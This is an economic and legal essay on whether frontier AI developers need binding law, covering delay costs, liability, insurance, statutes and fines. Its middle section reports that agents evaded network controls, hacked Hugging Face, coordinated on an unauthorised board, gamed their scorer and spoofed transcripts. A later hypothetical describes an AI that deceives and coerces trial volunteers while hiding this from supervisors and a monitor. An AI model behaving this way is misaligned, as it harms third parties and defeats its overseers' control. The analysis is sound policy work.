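Anthropic first sold shares to the public in late 2026, after filing the required prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* take their figures from the company's filings. OpenAI is still private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) rely partly on anonymous sources.

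| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion (company) | $10 billion (one unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October (company) | "Close to" $50 billion at the end of September (chief financial officer); $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without stock options and similar claims (price of the share offering) | $1.25 trillion (press reports of its latest financing) |

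Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

### What a delay costs

Most of this revenue comes from selling something useful, and a careful company would earn it too. A company is tempted to skip a precaution by the extra money it would earn without it.

Anthropic has published one figure close to this. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when investigations are slow. The sum overstates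 the gain from lax enforcement, because some of the customers would have followed the rules under stricter enforcement and kept buying. But even a tenth of it would be about $200 million.

The evidence on early release is less direct. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If those models had been delayed by six months, many customers would have kept paying for older ones, so the company would not necessarily have lost 80 percent of its revenue, but other customers might have left. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut their spending as soon as a rival offers something better.

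OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, but then stalled. The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. Releasing a model early therefore earns little if the model doesn't impress customers. A company gains most from speed when its new model is clearly ahead of the others, which is also when people know least about the model's dangers.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If it kept growing at that pace, falling one month behind would reduce its revenue by about $0.8 billion if its customers returned within a month, and by $10 billion if it stayed behind for a year. This rough estimate attributes all of the growth to new models, which is surely too much. But the company would save little on costs, because it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of its sales.

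PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives a reason to think that delay does less harm to a developer. Its analysts estimate that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that customers who have built a developer's tools into their own systems find it expensive to switch. An established developer could therefore release a model a month late and keep most of its customers. But the expense of switching also makes it more valuable to be first with new customers, since they will tend to stay.

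Managers may also be looking beyond next year's sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A manager who believes this will see a delay as a threat to the company's survival.

Anthropic's legal form is meant to weaken such pressures. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Investors therefore cannot easily make the company hurry, but competition from rivals still can. Anthropic did delay the initial training of a new model by more than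 a month to protect its technology from theft. This shows it will accept some delay, although theft would have hurt Anthropic itself.

A month's advantage is therefore probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a leading developer, and possibly billions. This private gain is large enough to meet the theory's condition, at least for decisions about when to release a model.

### The intrusions of 2026

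In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they broke into parts of its own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also gained access to other outside systems.

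OpenAI let three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work in its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

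METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored by the scoring program. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a good score, and the harm to Hugging Face was incidental. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence is imperfect because the investigators found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

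OpenAI had missed several warnings. It acknowledged in its technical report that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier (CyberScoop, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not check why nobody stopped it then because their report covers only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the last week of that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

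In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promised tighter network controls, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. It also found that the guardrails already used in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

That finding complicates the case for law, because this harm did not require a large private gain. OpenAI already had a precaution that would probably have caught the problem, and using it in research would presumably have been much less burdensome than a month's delay. The company seems to have acted more out of carelessness than temptation. Law can reduce carelessness too, because a manager who expects a penalty has a reason to check.

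The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. An outside testing environment allowed internet access against instructions, and four models entered other organisations' systems during exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours. One of them obtained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight or worked together. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

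No injuries have been reported from these intrusions. The victims lost privacy and spent time and money on repairs, but laws against hacking and negligence already cover such losses. The harm done so far would, by itself, justify only enforcing existing law. The intrusions matter more as evidence about the future. They show that agents at leading companies can break into other people's systems before anyone stops them, but they do not show how likely an agent is to cause a disaster.

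### Rare catastrophic harm

Some of the highest estimates of the danger come from people who build AI. Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger puts it at over 10 percent within ten years, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

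Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, and the people who make them may have an interest in the answer. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings might be "PR and marketing" as the companies prepared to sell shares. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus to sound like a normal company.

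More testing may not settle whether a model is safe. Anthropic told investors that its models may be aware of being evaluated, which severely limits its ability to judge their safety. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

The theory requires an estimate of the risk from each decision rather than the total danger, because law acts on particular decisions. Suppose that developers release 100 advanced models over the next ten years and that each carries the same risk. A total risk of 10 percent then comes to about 1 in 1,000 per release, and 0.1 percent to about 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that proper testing would prevent it. A company would gain $1 billion by skipping the tests and releasing its model a month early, and a law requiring the tests would cost $0.5 billion per release.

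| | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from skipping the tests | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Benefit of the law, after subtracting the company's lost gain | $9 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| Net benefit after the cost of the law | $8.5 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| Net benefit if the company's gain does not count | $9.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |

The law's benefits far exceed its costs at the higher probability and fall short of them at the lower one, whether or not the company's gain is counted. Counting the gain changes the result only when the probability is between 5 and 15 in 100,000. In that range, the gain should probably count only in part, because much of what a company earns by releasing early comes from sales its rivals would otherwise have made.

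A lawmaker who is unsure which probability is right can weigh both. Giving the higher figure a 15 percent chance of being right and the lower one an 85 percent chance yields an expected harm of about $1.6 billion per release, which is above the $1.5 billion at which the law breaks even. Doubting the higher figure is therefore not enough reason to oppose the law on these numbers, because a sceptic would need to be more than 85 percent confident in the lower one.

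This reasoning can be pushed too far. If human survival has unlimited value, even a tiny probability of extinction justifies any expense, and so does any made-up danger. The probability has to rest on some evidence, such as tests or past incidents, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

A catastrophe might also ruin the company that caused it, which gives its owners a selfish reason to be careful. But they cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 in 10,000, a company worth $1 trillion would gain $1 billion by releasing early and expect to lose only $0.5 billion, while the expected harm to everyone else would be $5 billion. The companies that think the risk is lowest will also be the most willing to release.

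### The dispute over binding rules

Few people in this dispute deny that a large enough harm can justify a law. They disagree about the other quantities in the calculation.

Some developers argue that competition makes norms too weak. Early in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulatory help, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's later conduct supports the argument. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. The company said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, for which it thinks today's safeguards are inadequate. The release is consistent with that position, but the position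 also means the call did not require Anthropic to give up anything it was about to sell.

Some researchers also want binding rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes that Britain create a regulator that would apply broad principles flexibly to the most advanced AI development. British regulators have mostly governed the use of AI rather than its development. That approach can miss harms like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a developer's own tests.

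The US administration disputes the premise that norms are too weak. It has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, preferring "self-policing", according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also believes that law would cost more than its supporters admit. Basu reports that Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If he is right about its benefits, a month's delay might cost society far more than the $1 billion the company loses. This is a serious objection to rules that delay every release, but a much weaker one to a duty to report incidents, which need not delay anything.

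Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". His objection also concerns the cost of law. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on compliance, that would be less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Established companies might then gain more from losing competitors than they spend on compliance.

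Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but an exempt company might soon release a model as dangerous as those that prompted the law. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Basing the exemption on what a model can do, rather than on the size of its developer, would be safer but would require testing each model.

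Others believe that existing law is enough. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, argued in 2017 that overarching regulation of machine learning would be inappropriate. The next year, a House of Lords committee also found existing regulation sufficient because it thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than the popular fears. That premise about the size of the harm has become harder to defend as models have become more capable.

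One can make the American version of this argument while accepting that the harm may be large. Ferguson and Trump dispute that new sanctions are necessary. Both say the government will strictly enforce existing law, and a federal task force is considering how liability law could apply to AI companies. Existing law is probably adequate for a break-in with an identifiable victim and a repair bill, but it is much less likely to be adequate for a harm that nobody could afford to pay for.

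### Three acts by the same company

Shavell's conditions apply to conduct, so it is too broad to ask whether AI companies as a whole meet them. The same company can do some things that call for law and others that are best left to public criticism. For example, a company being worth $1 trillion is no reason for a special law about how it buys office furniture.

A company that releases an advanced model without testing it for dangerous capabilities may gain $1 billion or more, on the rough figures above, and the expected harm may be even greater. Neither is true of a small model that sorts spam, so the case for law depends on what the model can do. It is also hard to define an untested model. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic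 S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A law would have to specify which tests a company must run. A law that applied only to releases would not have prevented the July breach.

Hiding an incident is a clearer case for law, even if the incident itself was minor. Employees, customers and rivals cannot punish conduct they never hear about. The private gain can be very large. If the news would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1 percent, hiding it saves shareholders $15 billion. With a one in five chance of discovery, hiding pays unless an exposed cover-up would cost more than five times as much as an honest announcement. A duty to report is a small burden compared with the harm from hiding, which leaves other victims unaware that they need to protect themselves and may lead other developers to repeat the mistake.

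Norms did have some effect in July. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and later let outsiders investigate. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. An incident the victim never noticed would be a harder test of a company's honesty. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. A legal duty would extend these practices to companies that would prefer to keep quiet.

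Writing a vague safety policy does no direct harm. The company keeps some freedom to change its mind, and the vagueness may be honest, since nobody yet knows which tests will matter most. A policy also does not have to cover everything. Anthropic, for example, limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to its most central measures and deals with other legal requirements in separate documents. If the state punished vagueness, companies that were free to publish nothing would probably publish less. Public criticism, such as the grades that Stelling and colleagues gave, is a milder remedy. But once the law makes published promises enforceable, a company can avoid enforcement by promising nothing definite, which gives lawmakers good reason to prescribe what a policy must contain.

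## Which kind of law: liability, safety rules and the size of penalties

A legislature that finds social norms too weak can make companies pay for harm after it happens (liability) or tell them beforehand what precautions to take (ex ante regulation). Drivers face both. If a drunk driver kills a child, her family can sue him. The police can also fine drunk drivers who hit nobody.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. For AI developers, these factors do not all favour the same method.

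### What companies and officials know

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk best. A later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003), gives the example of an exposed live wire. An official who does not know how likely people are to step on it cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it there, but a court can measure the injury afterwards. If only the state knows that an insecticide is carcinogenic, however, a farmer will not worry about lawsuits, so the state has to warn him or ban the product.

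An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong, while officials mostly do not, which favours liability over safety rules. But the developer may not know how dangerous the model is, since a model can behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might also learn what no single developer knows, such as that models at four companies had escaped in the same way. Officials may therefore become better at setting safety rules once the law requires companies to report to them.

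Some precautions are also easier for officials to regulate than others. Shavell observes that fire regulations require sprinklers, which an inspector can easily judge and check, but usually ignore how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. An inspector could similarly check whether an AI developer keeps an incident log or has disconnected its test systems from the internet, but could not easily tell whether its researchers take a worrying result seriously. Liability can give the company a reason to take both kinds of precaution.

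### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If a $3 billion precaution would remove the danger, taking it would save society a net $7 billion but cost the company a net $2 billion, so a company that cares only about money will not take it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full judgment against it.

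The leading developers, though now worth over $1 trillion, might be unable to pay damages for a catastrophe. Most of that value is investors' expectation of future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court reached a verdict. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) notes that even a large firm can often do more harm than its assets would cover.

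How much the problem matters depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.8 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected payment from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full $1 billion. Negligence gives the company this incentive only if the court knows about the precaution and considers it part of reasonable care. Neither rule would make the company spend $3 billion on precautions, because its expected payment is only $1 billion.

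A safety rule can deter a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause, because the state can penalize the firm before any harm occurs. Shavell imagines an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and gives the person who does it a benefit of 50. If he pays only when harm occurs, he must have assets of at least 500 to be deterred. If the state instead fines him 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Similarly, a developer worth $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe but could pay a $10 billion fine for skipping a required precaution. However, someone has to discover the omission while everything still seems to be going well.

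### Escaping a lawsuit

Liability also fails when the victims do not know whom to sue. Shavell's examples are health and environmental harms, which may be hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that harm from AI will usually be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases. That is likely when an agent runs on its developer's computers, which keep records, but less likely when a criminal has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

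Several models may also contribute to one crime. Suppose a terrorist used three companies' models to plan an attack and nobody can tell which one supplied the crucial step. Civil courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Each company has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so the victims might recover nothing. A court could instead make each company pay a third of the damages. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1980, when it allowed women harmed by the drug DES to recover from manufacturers according to their market shares.

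If victims sue successfully only half the time, doubling the damages restores the company's incentive to be careful. But it also makes the company less likely to be able to pay.

Some harms are too indirect for any such remedy. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure to hurry, releases something dangerous. OpenAI might be liable for the result, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil accepts that such cases may call for direct regulation of open models.

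### What each method costs to run

Shavell (2012) shows that negligence has a built-in cost advantage over regulation because courts deal only with the small share of risky behaviour that ends in harm, whereas inspectors have to check people who may never hurt anyone. In the 2003 chapter he guessed that punishing all careless behaviour that could cause accidents would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as courts now hear.

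That advantage is large for drivers, who number in the millions, but much smaller for frontier AI developers, who are so few that an agency could assign a team to each one. A trial about how a model caused harm would also be expensive, since both sides would need experts.

Courts also make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage firms from entering a market or developing new products. When innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, it may therefore be better to collect some information about firms' risks in advance and base safety standards on it. A developer might prefer a strict rule it understands to a lenient legal standard that a jury could misapply.

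### Why both are often better than either

Shavell's 1983 model explains why both inspectors and courts deal with risks such as fire. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones must set the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability gives dangerous firms more reason than safe ones to take care, but still too little if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

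Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm at one firm and $400 million at another. If a firm spends *x* million dollars on safety, its chance of an accident is 1 in *x*. The total cost to society, which is safety spending plus expected harm, is lowest when the safer firm spends $10 million and the more dangerous one $20 million. That total is then $60 million. The table shows how close each method comes to that minimum, assuming that both firms can pay damages but that victims do not always sue.

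| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Best single safety standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | $61.5 million | $63.2 million | $61.0 million |
| 9% | $109.0 million | $63.2 million | $63.2 million |

A regulator relying on the standard alone would require both firms to spend about $15.8 million. When victims sue 64 percent of the time, the regulator can reduce the requirement to $10 million, because the fear of lawsuits makes the dangerous firm spend $16 million. When they sue only 9 percent of the time, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to keep the requirement at about $15.8 million.

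AI developers seem closer to the second row for catastrophic harm, because they could not pay for it, and closer to the first for ordinary injuries. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), the working-paper version of Shavell's 1984 article, similarly concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Complying with a safety rule does not generally protect a firm from lawsuits, so a developer that passed every inspection could still have to pay for harm from hazards the inspectors missed.

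### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. He would make developers strictly liable and have them pay for the catastrophic risk when they cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

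Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would therefore give each victim an extra $20 million.

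The total matches the expected harm, but the company's incentive also depends on how likely it was to face the lawsuit. If deploying the system had only a 10 percent chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion. If the chance was below 2 percent, the award would have to exceed $100 billion, and a company worth $100 billion would be judgment-proof again. Weil recognises that his proposal works badly if such warning shots are unlikely. Even if they are common, the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

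American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award them, and Weil doubts that victims could prove either in most AI cases. The punitive award in his example is 200 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could relax the malice requirement, but he would prefer legislatures to act because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build.

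A jury would struggle to tell a 0.2 percent risk from a 0.02 percent one, even though the award would be $2 billion in the first case and $200 million in the second. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. A jury would have seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation avoids the problem, but regulators can revise a bad estimate before the next model, while a company cannot easily recover from a mistaken award of several billion dollars.

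### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it could afford a policy or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it might demand precautions that an optimistic developer would skip.

Insurance would solve the judgment-proof problem if insurers could cover the whole loss. For a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in harm, an insurer would need to charge at least $10 billion, so the developer would pay for the full risk in advance. But insurers might not be able to cover that much, as Anthropic warned its investors. If they could cover only $200 billion, the premium would be about $2 billion, and the developer would still ignore most of the danger. A law that still required $1 trillion of cover would in practice be a ban,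 because developers couldn't buy that much.

The insurer must also be able to see the developer's precautions. Otherwise it will charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and insurance will reduce their incentive to be careful.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance and limited their liability for larger losses. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested it as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, to give them a reason to look for better methods. His argument about incentives is persuasive, but it leaves open who will compensate victims after the developer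 goes bankrupt.

### What existing tort law can do

Lawsuits over AI already depend on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injuries. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan says that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers. Some American states may also treat AI models as products and hold their makers to stricter standards, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

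Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis of liability. Negligence covers careless conduct of any kind, whereas product liability generally applies only when someone has sold or distributed the product. A developer that lets thieves copy a dangerous model, or loses control of one during its own tests, has not sold or distributed it, so product liability generally would not apply.

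He and Weil disagree most sharply about strict liability. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion, bring other people $5 billion of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, and do $4 billion of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would leave society $3 billion better off. A developer liable only for negligence would release it, but a strictly liable developer would not, because it would expect to lose $2 billion. Weil answers that the government should subsidise the benefits directly. If the expected harm were $8 billion, the release would do more harm than good. Strict liability would still prevent it, while negligence would permit it unless a court decided that releasing the model was itself careless. The choice therefore depends on whether a government is more likely to subsidise the benefits too little or a court is more likely to overlook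 the harm.

Strict liability also has an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work. Weil points out that courts applying a negligence standard require only well-established safety practices, so a developer gains little from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so every safety improvement saves it money.

Ramakrishnan would like judges to fill some gaps in negligence law. For example, if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so that victims don't have to pay for an expensive investigation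 of how the company trained its model.

Ramakrishnan's most important objection applies to liability of every kind. A developer that looks for dangers and writes down what it finds may be producing evidence for the people who later sue it. Weil's proposed punitive damages could make this worse, because the best evidence of catastrophic risk would often be the developer's own estimate, and a developer that never made one would be harder to sue. Society depends heavily on these companies to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse. He wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

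### The statutes

Legislators have begun to create such duties. Three statutes penalise a developer for failing to meet a duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt: the European Union's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act (short for Responsible AI Safety and Education) and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The table gives the rules for the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
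|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure models and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents |
| Which developers | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Those that train models with over 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds as California's, after amendment |
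| Deadline for reporting | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

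The European rules go furthest because they require developers to reduce the risks as well as describe them. California and New York mostly let each developer write its own framework and then hold the developer to it. This approach makes sense because developers know more about the subject than officials do, but it also rewards developers for making vague promises.

Firms must report an incident only if it fits the legal definition. In California, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to warn officials about future disasters should cover such near misses more clearly, because officials can learn from them with less harm than from a disaster.

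Tort law still applies alongside the statutes. In SB 53, as Ramakrishnan notes, California's legislature found that safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. Another California law prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

### Enforcement so far

Private plaintiffs sued before any of these penalties took effect. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over harm to a teenager. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. Ramakrishnan also lists nine lawsuits filed against OpenAI between August and December 2025, seven of them on one day. The allegations in one resemble a chatbot encouraging a young user to kill himself. Those in another resemble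 a chatbot confirming a disturbed man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, after which he killed her.

Liability should work best in these cases. Each victim is identifiable, the conversations leave a record, and a large company can afford the damages. A settlement also gives the company a reason to improve its product without an official deciding how a chatbot should talk. But success in such cases would be little evidence that liability can deter a catastrophe.

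Federal officials are also investigating. On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a public promise about safety. However, the investigation itself may be the main burden for a company that breaks this general ban for the first time, because the company usually receives an order to stop and the FTC can seek a fine if it disobeys.

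### What a fine has to exceed

As with the drunk driver, the expected fine must exceed the gain from breaking the rule to deter a developer. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion, so the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. The table shows how likely the developer must consider the maximum fine before it no longer expects to profit from breaking the rule.

| Gain from the breach | Fine of $1 million | Fine of 3 percent of turnover |
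|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 50% | 0.03% (1 in 3,000) |
| $1 million | 100% | 0.07% (1 in 1,500) |
| $100 million | Not enough even if certain | 6.7% |
| $1 billion | Not enough even if certain | 67% |
| $2 billion | Not enough even if certain | Not enough even if certain |

A $1 million fine that this company is sure to pay deters it no more than a 1 in 1,500 chance of paying a fine of 3 percent of turnover. No amount of inspection can make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. If releasing a model a month early is worth $1 billion, California would have to prove about 1,000 separate violations to take that gain away, even if it were sure to catch every violation.

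The smaller fine is still useful for duties that cost little to obey. Shavell points out that the state can make a firm install $1,000 worth of fire extinguishers with a fine of just over $1,000, however much damage a fire would do, as long as the fine is certain to be imposed. Likewise, a $1 million fine is probably enough to make a large developer publish a document on time, but it is far too little to make the developer report an incident if reporting it would cut the company's market value by billions.

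The maximum European fine is also smaller than it looks for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover grew from $20 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum would be $0.6 billion rather than $1.5 billion, and so less than the $1 billion gain. The developer may also reasonably expect to be fined less than the maximum.

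One remedy is to raise the maximum fine. If a breach is worth $1 billion to the developer and has a 50 percent chance of being detected, the fine must exceed $2 billion, or 4 percent of a $50 billion turnover, to deter it. If the breach does $10 billion in expected harm, making the developer pay for that harm would require a fine of $20 billion. A lawmaker who is sure that the conduct is wrong only needs to deter it, so the smaller fine is enough, and the developer is more likely to be able to pay it.

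It may be easier to increase the chance of detection. Shavell suggested paying larger rewards to people who report violations, especially employees. If a reward raised the chance of detection from 30 to 70 percent, the expected European fine would rise from $450 million to $1.05 billion, and a breach worth $1 billion would no longer be profitable. A reward could also compensate employees for shares they might lose by speaking out.

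When no realistic fine is large enough to deter a firm, the state can prevent the conduct instead, as it does when it refuses to let an unsafe nuclear plant operate. The AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that released its model a month early would gain little if it then had to withdraw it for two months. But this power doesn't work once thousands of people have downloaded the model, because nobody can recall their copies.

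## When law is too costly or weakens the norms it supports

A fine may deter a developer that is already restrained by its employees' consciences and concern for its reputation. The formula for when law is worth adding holds these moral sanctions fixed, but a law can weaken them, which economists call crowding out.

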